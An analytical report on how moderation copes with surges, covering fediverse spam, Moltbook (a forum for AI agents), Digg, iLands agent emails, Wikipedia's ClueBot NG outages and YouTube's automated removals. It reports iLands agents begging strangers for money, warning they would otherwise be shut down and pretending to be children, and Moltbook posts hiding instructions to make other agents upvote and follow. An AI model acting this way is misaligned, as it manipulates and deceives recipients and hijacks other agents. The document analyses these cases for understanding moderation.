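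The spam on Sunny Garden lasted almost a week. By the end, the affected servers had either closed registration or ended up on many other servers' blocklists, but the administrator had the impression that the spam stopped because the senders had made peace or got bored. If so, moderators contained the spam without ending it. Mastodon then changed its software so that new servers start with registration closed.

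In October 2024 somebody apparently used the same script again. Each post mentioned ten people, and hundreds of thousands of users received notifications. In February administrators had concentrated on blocking, but it was hard to tell so many independent servers what to block without also showing the spammers how to adapt. IFTAS's *Coordinated Community Response Mitigates Fediverse Spam Attack* (2024) describes how, in October, volunteers working with IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports moderators, contacted the servers sending the spam instead. There were fewer than a hundred of these, whereas up to 30,000 servers, relays and other services might have needed a warning.

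Contacting the sources of spam takes much less work than having every administrator block them. If 30,000 administrators each blocked 100 servers, they would make three million decisions. A shared blocklist reduces this to 30,000 imports, but contacting the sources takes at most 100 conversations. The volunteers translated their alert into Japanese and Chinese, tracked replies in a spreadsheet and complained to hosting companies when nobody answered. After 24 hours, ten servers were still sending spam. In the end, six turned out to be "ghost ships" with nobody in charge, and IFTAS added them to a list that subscribing servers block automatically. Almost all the spam had stopped within 48 hours. IFTAS acknowledges that some of the improvement over February may have come from Mastodon's software change rather than from contacting the sources.

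### A surge of newcomers that moderators absorbed

Large numbers of new accounts don't always overwhelm moderators. *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill, 2016) studied NoSleep, a Reddit forum for horror stories. The title refers to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, where regulars dreaded the arrival of new university students each September. In 1994, America Online connected its customers to Usenet, and newcomers began arriving all year.

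NoSleep had taken four years to reach 240,000 subscribers. On 7 May 2014, Reddit began automatically subscribing every new user to it, and the number doubled in less than a month. The subreddit had about a dozen moderators. Newcomers also had to learn an odd rule that readers must treat every story as true, which even a comment praising the writing breaks.

Kiene and colleagues interviewed 12 people, four of them moderators, and concluded that the forum had avoided serious damage. They suggest three reasons. First, the moderators were strict and consistent, and they used a private forum to agree on announcements before they acted. Second, ordinary members helped enforce the rules by reporting bad comments or voting them down until Reddit hid them, which reduced the moderators' workload. Third, software helped. AutoModerator caught simple violations, the comment box displayed a reminder of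 the rules, and a limit on how often anyone could post a story kept individual newcomers from taking over.

The moderators tightened the rules on believable stories and banned demons and vampires, which annoyed experienced writers who felt they could handle such material. One writer told the researchers that he now contributed less often.

The doubling of subscribers also overstates the increase in work, because Reddit had added these people automatically and many may never have posted. The arrival rate probably rose by less than the subscriber count, and it rose over weeks instead of seconds. People who choose to join can also overload a community, but some lose interest and leave, as happened on Mastodon after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Spencer-Smith and Tomaz report that Mastodon's monthly active users rose from 300,000 to 2.5 million in two months, which left many servers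 temporarily unavailable, and fell to 1.4 million by the end of January 2023.

### Which of these conditions do bots remove?

Scripted accounts never meet the first condition, because they don't learn the rules. Suppose 1,000 newcomers each break two rules before they understand how a forum works. Moderators handle 2,000 cases, after which the newcomers need no more attention than anyone else. Some of them begin to report other people's mistakes, so the surge adds to moderation capacity as well as to demand. Now suppose a script opens 1,000 accounts a day and each posts once. Moderators handle 2,000 cases in two days and 30,000 in a month, and the accounts get no easier to deal with. The person running the script does learn, but mainly how to get past the defences, as the raiders on Twitch did.

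Active moderators help less against bots, for different reasons on Twitch and the fediverse. Twitch streamers often had moderators present, but a typical raid ended before they could do much. On the fediverse, spammers used servers whose moderators had left. The fediverse's administrators also had to coordinate across thousands of servers and several languages, while NoSleep's dozen moderators could settle a policy in one private forum.

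Shared tools work best, provided they act without waiting for a person. NoSleep's votes and reports work on a story that people read for days, but they are too slow for a 16-second raid. Automatic checks did better. According to the administrator's notice of February 2024, the server hessen.social escaped the spam because it had long ago blocked the temporary email provider the script used. An AI agent that writes each message from scratch would get past filters for repeated text, but this kind of check would still stop it if it registered through the same provider.

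### What the case reports leave out

Administrators have little reason to write about an attack that failed. Huang (2024) reported that the server mstdn.plus had intercepted 111 automated registrations in about an hour, or one every 34 seconds, but did so to warn others during the wave. Nobody knows how many other servers stopped the script without reporting it or never encountered it, so nobody can work out what share of open servers it overwhelmed.

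Baselines are rare too, though Sunny Garden's administrator publishes monthly figures that provide a rough one. Members opened 57 reports in February 2024, and Sunny Garden Hub (2024) counted 15 that August, when the server had almost the same number of active users. If spam explains the whole difference, it added about six reports a day for a week. This estimate is rough because February also brought a jump in registrations and the totals cover every kind of report. One person could probably manage six extra reports a day, and the administrator resolved all 57. The burden of the wave seems to have come more from many administrators doing similar work at once than from an impossible load on any one of them.

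The Twitch data are much better but omit the channels that may have suffered most. Han and colleagues left out channels that averaged fewer than 100 viewers, to respect the privacy of small communities. Nearly 99% of streams have fewer than 50 viewers, and Digiday reported that the raids mainly hit small and mid-size streamers. The cutoff may be why the hours-long raids described in the interviews don't appear in the recordings. The data also cover only two weeks in the middle of the wave, so they can't show how much Twitch's later measures helped.

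The NoSleep study has the opposite bias, because the researchers chose a community that had survived. Only one of the 12 interviewees described himself as a former member, and people who left in frustration might have told a different story. Kiene and colleagues offer their three conditions as propositions for others to test. A proper test would also need to include forums that met the same conditions and collapsed anyway.

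None of these studies and reports measures how quickly moderators worked. The bots on Twitch posted for 16 seconds, but cleaning up after them may have taken much longer. Han and colleagues logged the commands that clear a user's messages from the chat, but their paper gives no clean-up times.

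## What has happened where AI agents post in large numbers?

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, is much better documented than the Twitch raids because researchers could download its public posts with their timestamps. It resembles Reddit, with votes, comment threads and topic communities called submolts. People may read it, but only agents are supposed to post.

Most of the agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its owner's computer and can browse the web and run commands. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains how an OpenClaw agent connects to Moltbook. The owner installs Moltbook's instructions and confirms the account by email and with a post on X. A scheduler called the heartbeat then wakes the agent at regular intervals. The agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server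 and works through it. It reads the feed and may comment or post.

Moltbook's operators can change how often agents visit the site by editing one file. On 5 February they shortened the interval between visits from about four hours to 30 minutes. With 10,000 agents connected, that would raise visits from 42 a minute to 333. Comments peaked at about the same time, at 2.2 million in a day. Checking them at 30 seconds each would have taken about 2,300 moderators an eight-hour shift. Posts grew even faster than comments, and the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32%.

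### The first five days

For *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected the 44,411 posts made by the end of 31 January. Agents posted 39 times on 28 January, 351 times on the 29th, 6,565 times on the 30th and 37,420 times on the 31st. The last figure averages 26 posts a minute. Ten moderators working around the clock could check 20 a minute if each post took 30 seconds.

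The number of communities surged before the number of posts did. Between 22:00 and 23:00 UTC on 30 January, accounts created 6,985 communities, nearly two a second and more than half of the 12,209 that existed a day later. Only 3,627 accounts had posted or created a community by the end of 30 January, so they had made an average of about three each, though a few scripts may have made most of them. Many communities probably stayed empty, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found posts in only 5,400 by 9 March, and more than a third of those had just one post. Moderators have nothing to review in an empty community, but a site like Reddit, where each community has its own volunteer moderators, could not recruit enough of them for 7,000 new communities in an hour.

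### The flood of 31 January

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) examined 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February and identified two spam campaigns that together produced 7,179 posts. Both ran on 31 January from the same two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman. One campaign repeated a slogan about agents uniting. The other looked like a friendly greeting but contained hidden instructions meant to make other agents upvote and follow.

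| Time on 31 January (UTC) | Posts | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 04:24 | 1 | Slogan |
| 15:49 | 199 | Slogan |
| 16:06 | 4,999 | Slogan |
| 16:33–16:34 | 1,019 | Greeting |
| 17:07–17:21 | 450 | Greeting |
| 17:48–17:52 | 135 | Greeting |
| 18:57–18:59 | 123 | Greeting |
| 20:06–20:08 | 157 | Greeting |
| 20:51–20:53 | 96 | Slogan |

The largest burst averaged 83 posts a second. Moltbook instructed agents to post no more than once every 30 minutes, and at that rate Hackerclaw would have needed 104 days to send 4,999 posts. The server evidently did not enforce the limit against this account.

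One account had sent nearly all of this flood, so a single moderator could have removed its posts in minutes. Apparently nobody did, since the posts were still available when 10a Labs downloaded its data on 12 and 13 February, almost two weeks later.

Jiang and colleagues report a smaller flood, of 4,535 posts by Hackerclaw. They grouped posts whose similarity in meaning was above a threshold, and the largest group came from this one account. 10a Labs counted by campaign, so its total also includes the second account, variants of the slogan and the unrelated greeting. Both collection periods cover 31 January, so they don't explain the gap, and the methods don't fully explain why Jiang and colleagues have 4,535 posts when 10a Labs has 4,999 in a single minute. Some posts may have fallen just below the similarity threshold, or one download may have missed them.

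### Was the harmful peak just this flood?

Jiang and colleagues had a language model rate every post on a five-level scale. Its ratings matched those of human raters for about 92% of a sample of 381 posts. They counted the top three levels (toxic, manipulative and malicious) as harmful. In the hour that began at 16:00 on 31 January, 4,995 posts were harmful, or 66.71% of that hour's posts. They compare this to how people can lose their individual judgement in a crowd, and suggest that the agents entered a kind of frenzy.

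The two biggest bursts in the table happened in that same hour. The percentage implies 7,488 posts in all, and 10a Labs's bursts account for 6,018 of them, which leaves 1,470 from everyone else. Even if every one of those 1,470 was harmful, the other 3,525 harmful posts, or 71%, must have come from the two spamming accounts. (This assumes that both downloads contained the same posts, which the differing counts put in some doubt.)

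The true share was probably well over 90%. The model rated 35 posts as toxic and 133 as manipulative in the previous hour, compared with 3,987 and 975 at 16:00. The 975 posts rated as manipulative are close in number to the greeting burst. Other agents were not posting unusually often. Without the spam, 1,470 posts remain at 16:00, fewer than the 1,686 posts on just two topics in the previous hour.

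One operator's script therefore skewed the figures for the whole site. Across the five days, 18.6% of posts were harmful. Excluding that hour lowers the share to 8.8% and the number of toxic posts from 4,634 to 647.

Jiang and colleagues also found that busier hours generally had a higher share of harmful content. The flood can't explain this, because the relationship is about as strong when they compare only the ranking of the hours, which a single extreme hour can hardly affect. Hours with 1,000 to 5,000 posts averaged 9.85% harmful content, while those with ten or fewer had almost none. But the quiet hours came mostly at the start, when new agents were introducing themselves, so harmful content may have increased because different accounts joined rather than because the site got busier.

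### How many of the accounts were autonomous?

Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents by 27 February, according to 10a Labs. Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 120,811 accounts with at least one post by 9 March, about 8% of the 10a Labs figure.

Researchers disagree about how many of these were AI agents acting on their own. Jiang and colleagues mostly treat the posts as the agents' own behaviour, and discuss whether agents might develop a civilisation. 10a Labs is more sceptical. People write the files that set an agent's personality, interests and posting rules, and they can also post directly through its account by sending commands to the site's programming interface. 10a Labs attributes the floods of 31 January to such commands, probably sent by a single operator. It also cites an analysis estimating that most active accounts may have involved some human influence, a category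 broad enough to include agents whose owners wrote their instructions and then left them alone.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents in the Wild* that agent activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. Because agents don't sleep, the researchers take this as indirect evidence that people were running most agents interactively. Another possible explanation is that OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, so an agent on a laptop stops when its owner closes the lid for the night, even if nobody has typed anything to it all day.

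The intervals between actions are better evidence, at least for the busiest accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the 100 most active accounts still running in March and found that about a quarter of the intervals were shorter than a second. One account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. That is much too fast for a program that reads posts and writes replies one at a time, but a script sending prepared text could easily do it.

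Much of the content on Moltbook could have been produced without a language model. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 64% of posts in the main community, which held most of the site's posts, were short, fixed-format commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. These commands made up about 40% of all posts on the site.

The studies also contradict each other about Sybil accounts. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names, duplicate posts or matching hours of activity, in 3,734 accounts, or 13.7% of those they studied. In the largest operation, 136 accounts posted the same token command 2,411 times. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that there were no bot farms, because nearly every agent was linked to a different X account. But 71% of those X accounts had no description and only the default picture, and the median number of followers was zero. An operator who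 opened a new X account for each agent would produce this pattern, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion seems more likely.

Moltbook's totals are a poor measure of how much autonomous agents post, because a few scripts can post more than thousands of agents that check in every half hour. This evidence doesn't show that autonomous agents were rare there. The difference between scripts and agents also matters to a moderator who wants to ask an account what it is trying to do, since an agent may answer but a simple script won't.

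### What moderation did Moltbook have?

Moltbook copied Reddit's voting system, which had eased the work of NoSleep's moderators, but its agents rarely downvoted anything. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes on posts, compared with 3.2 million upvotes. Ten accounts wrote about a fifth of the harmful material, and they received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Agents did reject a few posts. Jiang and colleagues found that a request to run an unfamiliar command was among the ten most downvoted posts, with 100 downvotes.

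Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the lack of voting to the checklist agents followed at each visit, which didn't mention upvoting. Moltbook's general documentation did encourage agents to upvote good posts. After the operators added upvoting to the checklist around 1 March, the share of comments with an upvote rose slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the data cover only the first few days after the change.

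The site had an AI moderator as well. These studies don't measure what it removed, but the slogan posts evidently survived it.

The operators introduced stricter rules in February, after the largest flood. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of the instruction files from a web archive and compared activity before and after each change. They conclude that hard limits work and gentle advice does not, but their figures are more mixed.

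On 8 February, Moltbook limited new accounts to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. The average number of actions on an account's first day fell by 88%, from 33 to four, but average posts barely changed, from 3.78 to 3.57. Because that average is still above the limit, some accounts probably got around it, unless the study measured the first day differently from the site. New accounts rose from 24,478 in the period before the change to 68,629 in the period after it, and their first-day posts rose from about 93,000 to 245,000. Moderators would therefore have had far more newcomers' posts to check, even though each newcomer was less active.

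A rule introduced on 14 February prohibited agents from promoting cryptocurrency in the main community. The number of posts doing so fell by 83%, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. The rule probably explains little of the decline, because other posts must have fallen by nearly 80% too. The site had just been through a surge that reached 148,897 posts in one day.

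In early February, Moltbook also added a CAPTCHA, which an account must solve before it can post. 10a Labs points out that a person can solve it by hand or use a language model. On 25 February, the operators introduced a mathematical puzzle that agents had to solve before a post became public. Posts then rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share flagged as spam nearly doubled. Zerhoudi and colleagues call this a failure, but the operators relaxed the rules on following other agents at the same time, which may have encouraged more posting.

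The puzzle seems to have held back most of the surge. After the change, the number of posts submitted rose by 160%, but the number verified rose by only 19%, from about 7,300 a day (60.3% of submissions) to about 8,700 (27.6%). The spam figures appear to cover all posts, including those still waiting for verification, so they don't show whether readers saw more spam.

Under the new checklist of about 1 March, agents were not to post merely because time had passed. Daily posts fell by 48%, to 17,616, although here too there were only a few days of data. Asking people to post less would be unlikely to have that effect on a human forum. The method works only on programs that download and follow the operators' instructions, which a script like Hackerclaw's need not do.

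Moltbook averaged 17,616 posts a day, or 12 a minute, which ten moderators could have checked if they had ignored the comments. By 9 March, 92.7% of the accounts with at least five actions had been inactive for more than two days. Some of those agents may only have been switched off for a while, but daily activity had been falling since 11 February, when 33,790 agents were active.

### Digg and the problem of false votes

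Some of Moltbook's vote totals were plainly wrong. Jiang and colleagues recorded one post with 316,857 upvotes when fewer than 13,000 accounts had posted or created a community. In later data from Zerhoudi and colleagues, no post has more than 7,858 upvotes. The site may have removed the false votes, or the later dataset may have missed the posts that had them.

False votes are harder to moderate than false posts because a vote has no text to read. Suppose 50 votes are enough to put an item on a site's front page. Someone with 50 accounts can supply them in seconds. If a moderator needs five minutes to check whether each account's vote was genuine, checking all 50 takes more than four hours. The moderator also has to suspect something first, since the item itself may be acceptable.

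Digg, a site where members share links and vote on them, closed partly because of this problem. Its founder, Kevin Rose, had bought it back with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of its old rival Reddit. They opened a public beta of the new version in January 2026, with communities, comments and votes much like Reddit's. On 13 March the company laid off most of its staff and closed the site.

Singh (2026), in *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge*, reported that the chief executive, Justin Mezzell, had published an explanation saying an "unprecedented" influx of AI agents and other automated accounts had undermined the site's voting. Once a site can't trust its votes and comments, he wrote, "you've lost the foundation a community platform is built on". The Daily Dot's *RIP Digg, again* adds that the company had tried various countermeasures and found none sufficient.

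Mezzell also blamed the market. Digg had failed to draw enough people away from established sites, and he conceded that presenting it as an alternative to them "wasn't imaginative enough". In its post on X about the layoffs, the company gave only this reason. The two causes probably made each other worse, because the same number of bots can outvote a small membership more easily than a large one. It is hard to say how much each mattered, because the account comes from a company explaining its own failure and neither report gives the share of votes that was false.

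Digg kept a small team to rebuild the site in a different form. Rose was to return full-time in April to lead it, and the company's podcast continued. Mezzell said that Digg was not going away.

### The iLands emails

In September 2026, journalists and academics began to complain about emails from AI agents on iLands, a platform where users set up agents to look for paid work online. According to Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the agents use their earnings to pay for the computing that keeps them running. Tedium's Ernie Smith received more than a dozen offers in three days, mostly to do his research for about $25. One began by pointing out that a poem on his website's error page repeats a myth.

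*An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) describes an agent that asked the games publication Rascal for access to its announcement section to advertise a five-page *Dungeons & Dragons* adventure. In *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, Tangermann (2026) complained of agents that begged for $20 and warned that they would otherwise be shut down, and of some that pretended to be children.

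Jeff Sebo, a New York University philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, said he had received about 40 emails in a week (Koebler, 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*). Nearly all of them opened with a reference to his research, and most asked for money in some form. Sometimes two arrived within half an hour.

The founder of iLands, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo. He said the company had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails, but that "the burden on recipients is just as real". Outsiders can't easily check the company's finding about itself, but it is plausible. An agent that must earn money to keep running, and can send email for almost nothing, has an obvious reason to write to strangers even without an order. Many agents with the same aim will also tend to find the same strangers, especially people whose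 published work is about AI.

Agents can cause the problem even when each one sends only a modest amount of email. Suppose 2,000 agents each email five people a week, chosen from the same 250 journalists and researchers. Each agent sends less than one email a day, which would be reasonable for a human freelancer. Together they send 10,000 a week, and each person on the list receives 40 on average, the number Sebo reported.

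Sebo could probably deal with 40 emails in less than an hour. The burden is larger when a whole profession has to do the same, much as hundreds of fediverse administrators each lost hours to the same spam. The source is also harder to stop. Twitch could sue two people over the hate raids, and a Moltbook moderator could have removed Hackerclaw, but banning one iLands agent would have spared Sebo perhaps one email in 40. A limit on each agent would also have done little unless it was extremely strict.

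Only iLands could see that dozens of its agents were writing to the same person. Tang said the company was considering rate limits, a way for people to stop all contact, and checks to keep several agents from approaching the same recipient. In the meantime, it added an unsubscribe link. Koebler confirmed that the link lets a recipient refuse all email from the platform at once. Recipients can use it only after the first email has arrived.

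## What happens when the reviewing capacity itself disappears?

When the number of actions surges, the kinds of actions change too, so it is hard to tell how much harm a larger team of moderators would have prevented. A sudden loss of reviewers or their tools is easier to interpret. If contributors behave as before and the clean-up gets worse, the loss is probably the cause. Researchers call this kind of accident a natural experiment, and Wikipedia had four in 2011.

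### Wikipedia without ClueBot NG

ClueBot NG is a bot that checks new edits to English Wikipedia for vandalism and reverts the ones it catches, restoring the article's previous version. In its early years, it made 1,500 to 2,500 reverts a day, according to *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?* by Samwalton9-WMF (2023), a staff member at the foundation that runs Wikipedia.

In the first half of 2011 the bot went down four times, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) compared edits made during these outages with edits made while the bot was running. They measured the time to revert, which is the time between an edit and its complete removal. They also compared the speed of bots, people using semi-automated tools and people working without them.

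The time to revert almost doubled during the outages. When the bot was running, most automated reverts came within a minute of the edit, and no other tool made these quick reverts when it stopped, according to a review of the paper in The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013). At first, people reverted a significantly smaller share of the edits made during an outage, but the share eventually reached its usual level.

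The median revert time can rise when the bot stops running even if the volunteers aren't overloaded. Suppose the bot makes 40 of every 100 reverts, all within a minute, and people take longer over the other 60. The median is then about the tenth-fastest human revert. Without the bot, the median rises to the middle of the human times, even if every volunteer works as fast as before.

The extra delay was probably a few minutes in a typical case. *Study of vandalism survival times* (Cobb, 2009) put the median life of vandalism on English Wikipedia at four minutes, although some subtle forms lasted for months. If the median was similar two years later, doubling it added about four minutes. In that time, many people could see the damage on a popular article, but few would on an obscure one. *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017)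 reports that the slower reverts led to twice as many views of vandalised articles.

### Would the volunteers have coped with more vandalism?

Wikipedia's volunteers could catch up only because they had time to spare. We can't tell from the outages how much, so the figures below are invented, except for the bot's 2,000 reverts a day. Suppose English Wikipedia receives 5,000 damaging edits a day, the bot reverts 2,000 (40%) of them, and volunteers have time to revert 6,000 a day.

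| Damaging edits a day | Volunteers' utilisation with the bot | Without the bot |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% | 83% |
| 7,500 | 75% | 125% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 167% |
| 50,000 | 500% | 833% |

Volunteers can do the bot's work themselves at 5,000 edits a day, but at 7,500, a two-week outage leaves 21,000 damaging edits in place. Once the bot is back, they have time for an extra 1,500 reverts a day, so clearing the backlog takes another two weeks. They catch up eventually, as they did in 2011, but much of the damage lasts for days. If vandalism rises tenfold, they fall behind even with the bot working.

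Experienced Wikipedia editors could no longer keep up with new contributions around 2004, according to earlier work by Halfaker and Riedl cited in *Timely Quality Problem Resolution in Peer-Production Systems* (Mindel, Aaltonen and colleagues, 2025). After that, Wikipedia relied increasingly on bots and automated tools.

Some tools only sort edits for people to check, and losing one can be just as serious. In early 2016, people made about 80,000 edits a day to Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of facts. At 30 seconds each, checking them all would take 667 hours a day. Sarabadani and colleagues built a classifier that cuts the number to check by 98%, leaving about 13 hours of work a day, while still catching 89% of the vandalism. If the classifier failed and patrollers spent those 13 hours on edits picked at random, they would find about 2% of the vandalism.

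Patrollers could do much better by checking only ordinary edits by users without advanced rights, which made up 4.5% of the researchers' sample. This would take about 30 hours a day and would include everything the researchers had labelled as vandalism, because they gave that label only to reverted edits in this group. They also looked at samples of reverted edits by trusted users and reverted merges of two entries, and found no vandalism. With this rule, losing the classifier would roughly double the work instead of making it impossible. But a flood of edits from new accounts would fall entirely within the group to be checked, so the rule would save far less.

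### When more people help and more bots don't

A program that reverts vandalism in seconds may do little for problems that take longer to fix. Mindel and colleagues studied 4,473 quality problems in Wikipedia articles and measured the time from detection to resolution. Problems were fixed faster in articles with more contributors, whether or not those contributors had edited the article before. The number of bots editing the article made no difference by itself.

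This result is compatible with the 2011 outages. ClueBot NG saved time mainly by finding vandalism almost at once, whereas the clean-up study measures time only from when someone has noticed the problem. The researchers also counted all bots that edited an article, and many bots do jobs unrelated to the problem.

Extra contributors helped less when fewer bots were editing the article, especially if they were new to it. The bots may have handled routine corrections that newcomers would otherwise have had to learn to make, though the study's statistics can't confirm this.

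Clean-up also took longer when editors cited policies to justify their changes, and extra contributors helped more when there were fewer citations. Editors probably cite policy more often in disputes, which take longer to settle anyway. The study had no sudden change comparable to the outages that could separate the effect of the citations from the effect of the dispute, so its results don't show that moderators should stop quoting the rules.

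### YouTube without most of its reviewers

Normally, YouTube's software flags a video that may break the rules and a person decides whether to remove it. Reviewers handle millions of flagged videos every quarter. In 2020 the company kept its reviewers at home because of the pandemic, so it had far fewer people to make these decisions.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options the company considered. It could flag fewer videos, so that the remaining reviewers could still check them, but this would leave more harmful ones online. YouTube chose instead to let its software remove videos without a human check, knowing that some would be harmless.

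The change is clear in the quarterly totals. The late 2019 figures come from Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period*. The 2020 figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter After COVID* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Successful appeals |
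|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | about 41,500 | 25% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% |

The first row may not be strictly comparable with the others. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that in June 2020 the company revised its appeal and reinstatement figures for late 2019.

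Removals rose by 87% in one quarter, although YouTube wrote that they had more than doubled. Removals more than tripled in violent extremism and child safety, where the company accepted more mistaken removals to miss fewer violations.

Software was already the first to flag about 90% of the videos YouTube removed in late 2019, and that share rose to about 95% in the spring of 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). There was a much larger change in how often a person checked the software's judgement before YouTube removed a video.

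The number of wrongful removals is very uncertain. Creators appealed about 2.9% of removals, nearly the same share as in the previous quarter, but the success rate of those appeals doubled. The 161,000 reinstated videos are a minimum because creators didn't appeal most removals. If the unappealed removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 5.6 million. That is surely too high, because creators with a good case are more likely to appeal, but the appeals data can't narrow the range much further.

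Relying on appeals saved a lot of labour, since YouTube's staff had 325,000 appeals to decide, compared with 11.4 million removals. But it did so partly by leaving creators to find the mistakes, and a creator who didn't know about appeals or had given up on the site would not have reported one. YouTube reduced the harm by assigning extra staff to appeals. It also stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties, for videos removed without human review, unless the software rated a violation as very likely.

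An arrangement like this may get worse the longer it lasts. YouTube also uses reviewers' decisions to train its software, so with fewer decisions the company has less information about where the software goes wrong.

This is a weaker natural experiment than the Wikipedia outages. The pandemic probably changed what people uploaded as well as who reviewed it, and YouTube chose how strict to make its software. If it had made the software less strict, removals would probably have fallen. The surge was temporary. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022* reports just over 4.4 million removals in that quarter, fewer than before the pandemic, with software flagging 93% of them first. But the rules, the number of violations and much else could have changed in those two years.

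### Skipping human review after the Christchurch attack

YouTube had already bypassed its reviewers once while they were still at work. On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live. Other people downloaded the video and uploaded copies. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, said in an interview carried by KETR (2019) that people uploaded about one copy a second at some points in the first few hours.

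YouTube staff worked through the night to remove copies of the New Zealand shooting video, but new ones appeared as soon as they removed old ones, according to The Independent. Engadget's *A New Zealand shooting video hit YouTube every second this weekend* (2019) reports that the company then let its software remove suspected copies as well as flag them.

The main difficulty may have been delay rather than a shortage of people. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds to recognise a copy, 30 reviewers could keep up with one upload a second, and a company of YouTube's size could presumably find 30. But by Little's law, if flagging and review take ten minutes, 600 copies are online at any moment, compared with five if software removes each copy after five seconds.

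The software could only do this for copies it recognised, and many uploaders had altered the video to get past it. In a part of the interview carried by WPSU (2019), Mohan also said that the first-person footage was unlike anything the software had learned from. He could not say whether YouTube had found every copy.

YouTube therefore made the remaining copies harder to find by suspending the option to sort search results by upload date and directing searches about the attack to news organisations, according to 1News' *YouTube saw 'tens of thousands' of Christchurch attack videos uploaded* (2019). These measures reduced the damage from copies that neither people nor software had caught, without requiring decisions about individual videos.

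Removing the human check was also less risky than it would be in 2020. The software was looking for one video, and almost any close match was likely to break the rules. It was most likely to make mistakes on news reports and commentary that used some of the footage. In 2020 the software had to screen dares, extremist speech and everything else on the site, where context matters far more.

Facebook, where the attacker had streamed the video, had to deal with many more copies. The Atlantic's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* (2019) reports that Facebook removed 1.5 million in the first 24 hours, an average of 17 a second. Its filters blocked 1.2 million of these (80%) at upload, but the other 300,000, more than three a second, got onto the site before Facebook removed them. The real success rate must have been lower, because the 1.5 million doesn't include copies that Facebook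 had not yet found.

### Slower, less accurate or less complete

Moderators who lose reviewing capacity have some choice about how their work gets worse. They can take longer to reach each decision, make more wrong decisions, or leave some actions unreviewed.

Suppose five of a forum's ten moderators leave. Posts keep arriving at 15 a minute, and one in ten breaks the rules. The remaining five can check ten posts a minute if they spend 30 seconds on each.

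| What the five moderators do | Situation after eight hours |
|---|---|
| Check every post as carefully as before | 2,400 posts are waiting, and a new one waits four hours |
| Spend 18 seconds on each post | The queue is short, but if the error rate has risen from 2% to 6%, the team has made 432 mistakes instead of 144 |
| Check a random 60% of posts | The queue is short and the decisions are as good as before, but 288 posts that break the rules are still up |

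Delay is the easiest of these failures to notice, since anyone can count the posts in the queue. It is also the easiest to repair if the damage is reversible, as it mostly is on a wiki. Mistakenly approved spam is harder to notice than a mistaken removal, because someone whose post is removed may complain, while spammers don't complain when their posts are approved.

Gaps in coverage can go unnoticed indefinitely, because an unreviewed post produces no decision for anyone to question. A forum can estimate how many violations it is missing if moderators check a random sample of unreviewed posts. In the last row of the table, a sample of 100 would contain about ten violations.

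One failure can also turn into another. If the five moderators clear the 2,400 waiting posts from the queue unread, the delay becomes a gap in coverage. If they approve all the posts with one click, it becomes an accuracy problem, although their records will show that they reviewed every post.

ClueBot NG may have developed a gap of this kind years after the famous outages. By the first half of 2023 it was making only 150 to 200 reverts a day, roughly a tenth of its early rate, though its maintainer, Damian Zaremba, had not notably changed its settings. He suspected that a limit on computing power had been holding the bot back since it moved to a new system in March 2022. Part of the program had restarted 17,751 times in 96 days, about once every eight minutes.

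Zaremba raised the limit, but it can't explain most of the decline. The bot's reverts had already fallen to between 150 and 250 a day in 2019, and the latest drop began two months before the move. Edits may have improved, or other defences may have stopped more vandalism before it reached the bot. The bot's detailed logs went back only about two days and probably would not have included edits it never checked.

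## Do people judge worse when they have too much to review?

Moderators who keep up by working faster or longer may judge each case differently. Overload tends to leave them searching for something that rarely appears and watching for it over a long time. Psychologists have studied both conditions for decades, but few of their experiments involve a growing queue, so they are only indirect evidence about overload. Code review provides more direct evidence, because software projects record who approved each change and when.

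### Missing what is rare

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss targets more often when they are rare, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when these are rare.

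People miss very rare targets even more often. In a game with 78 illegal items to find, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

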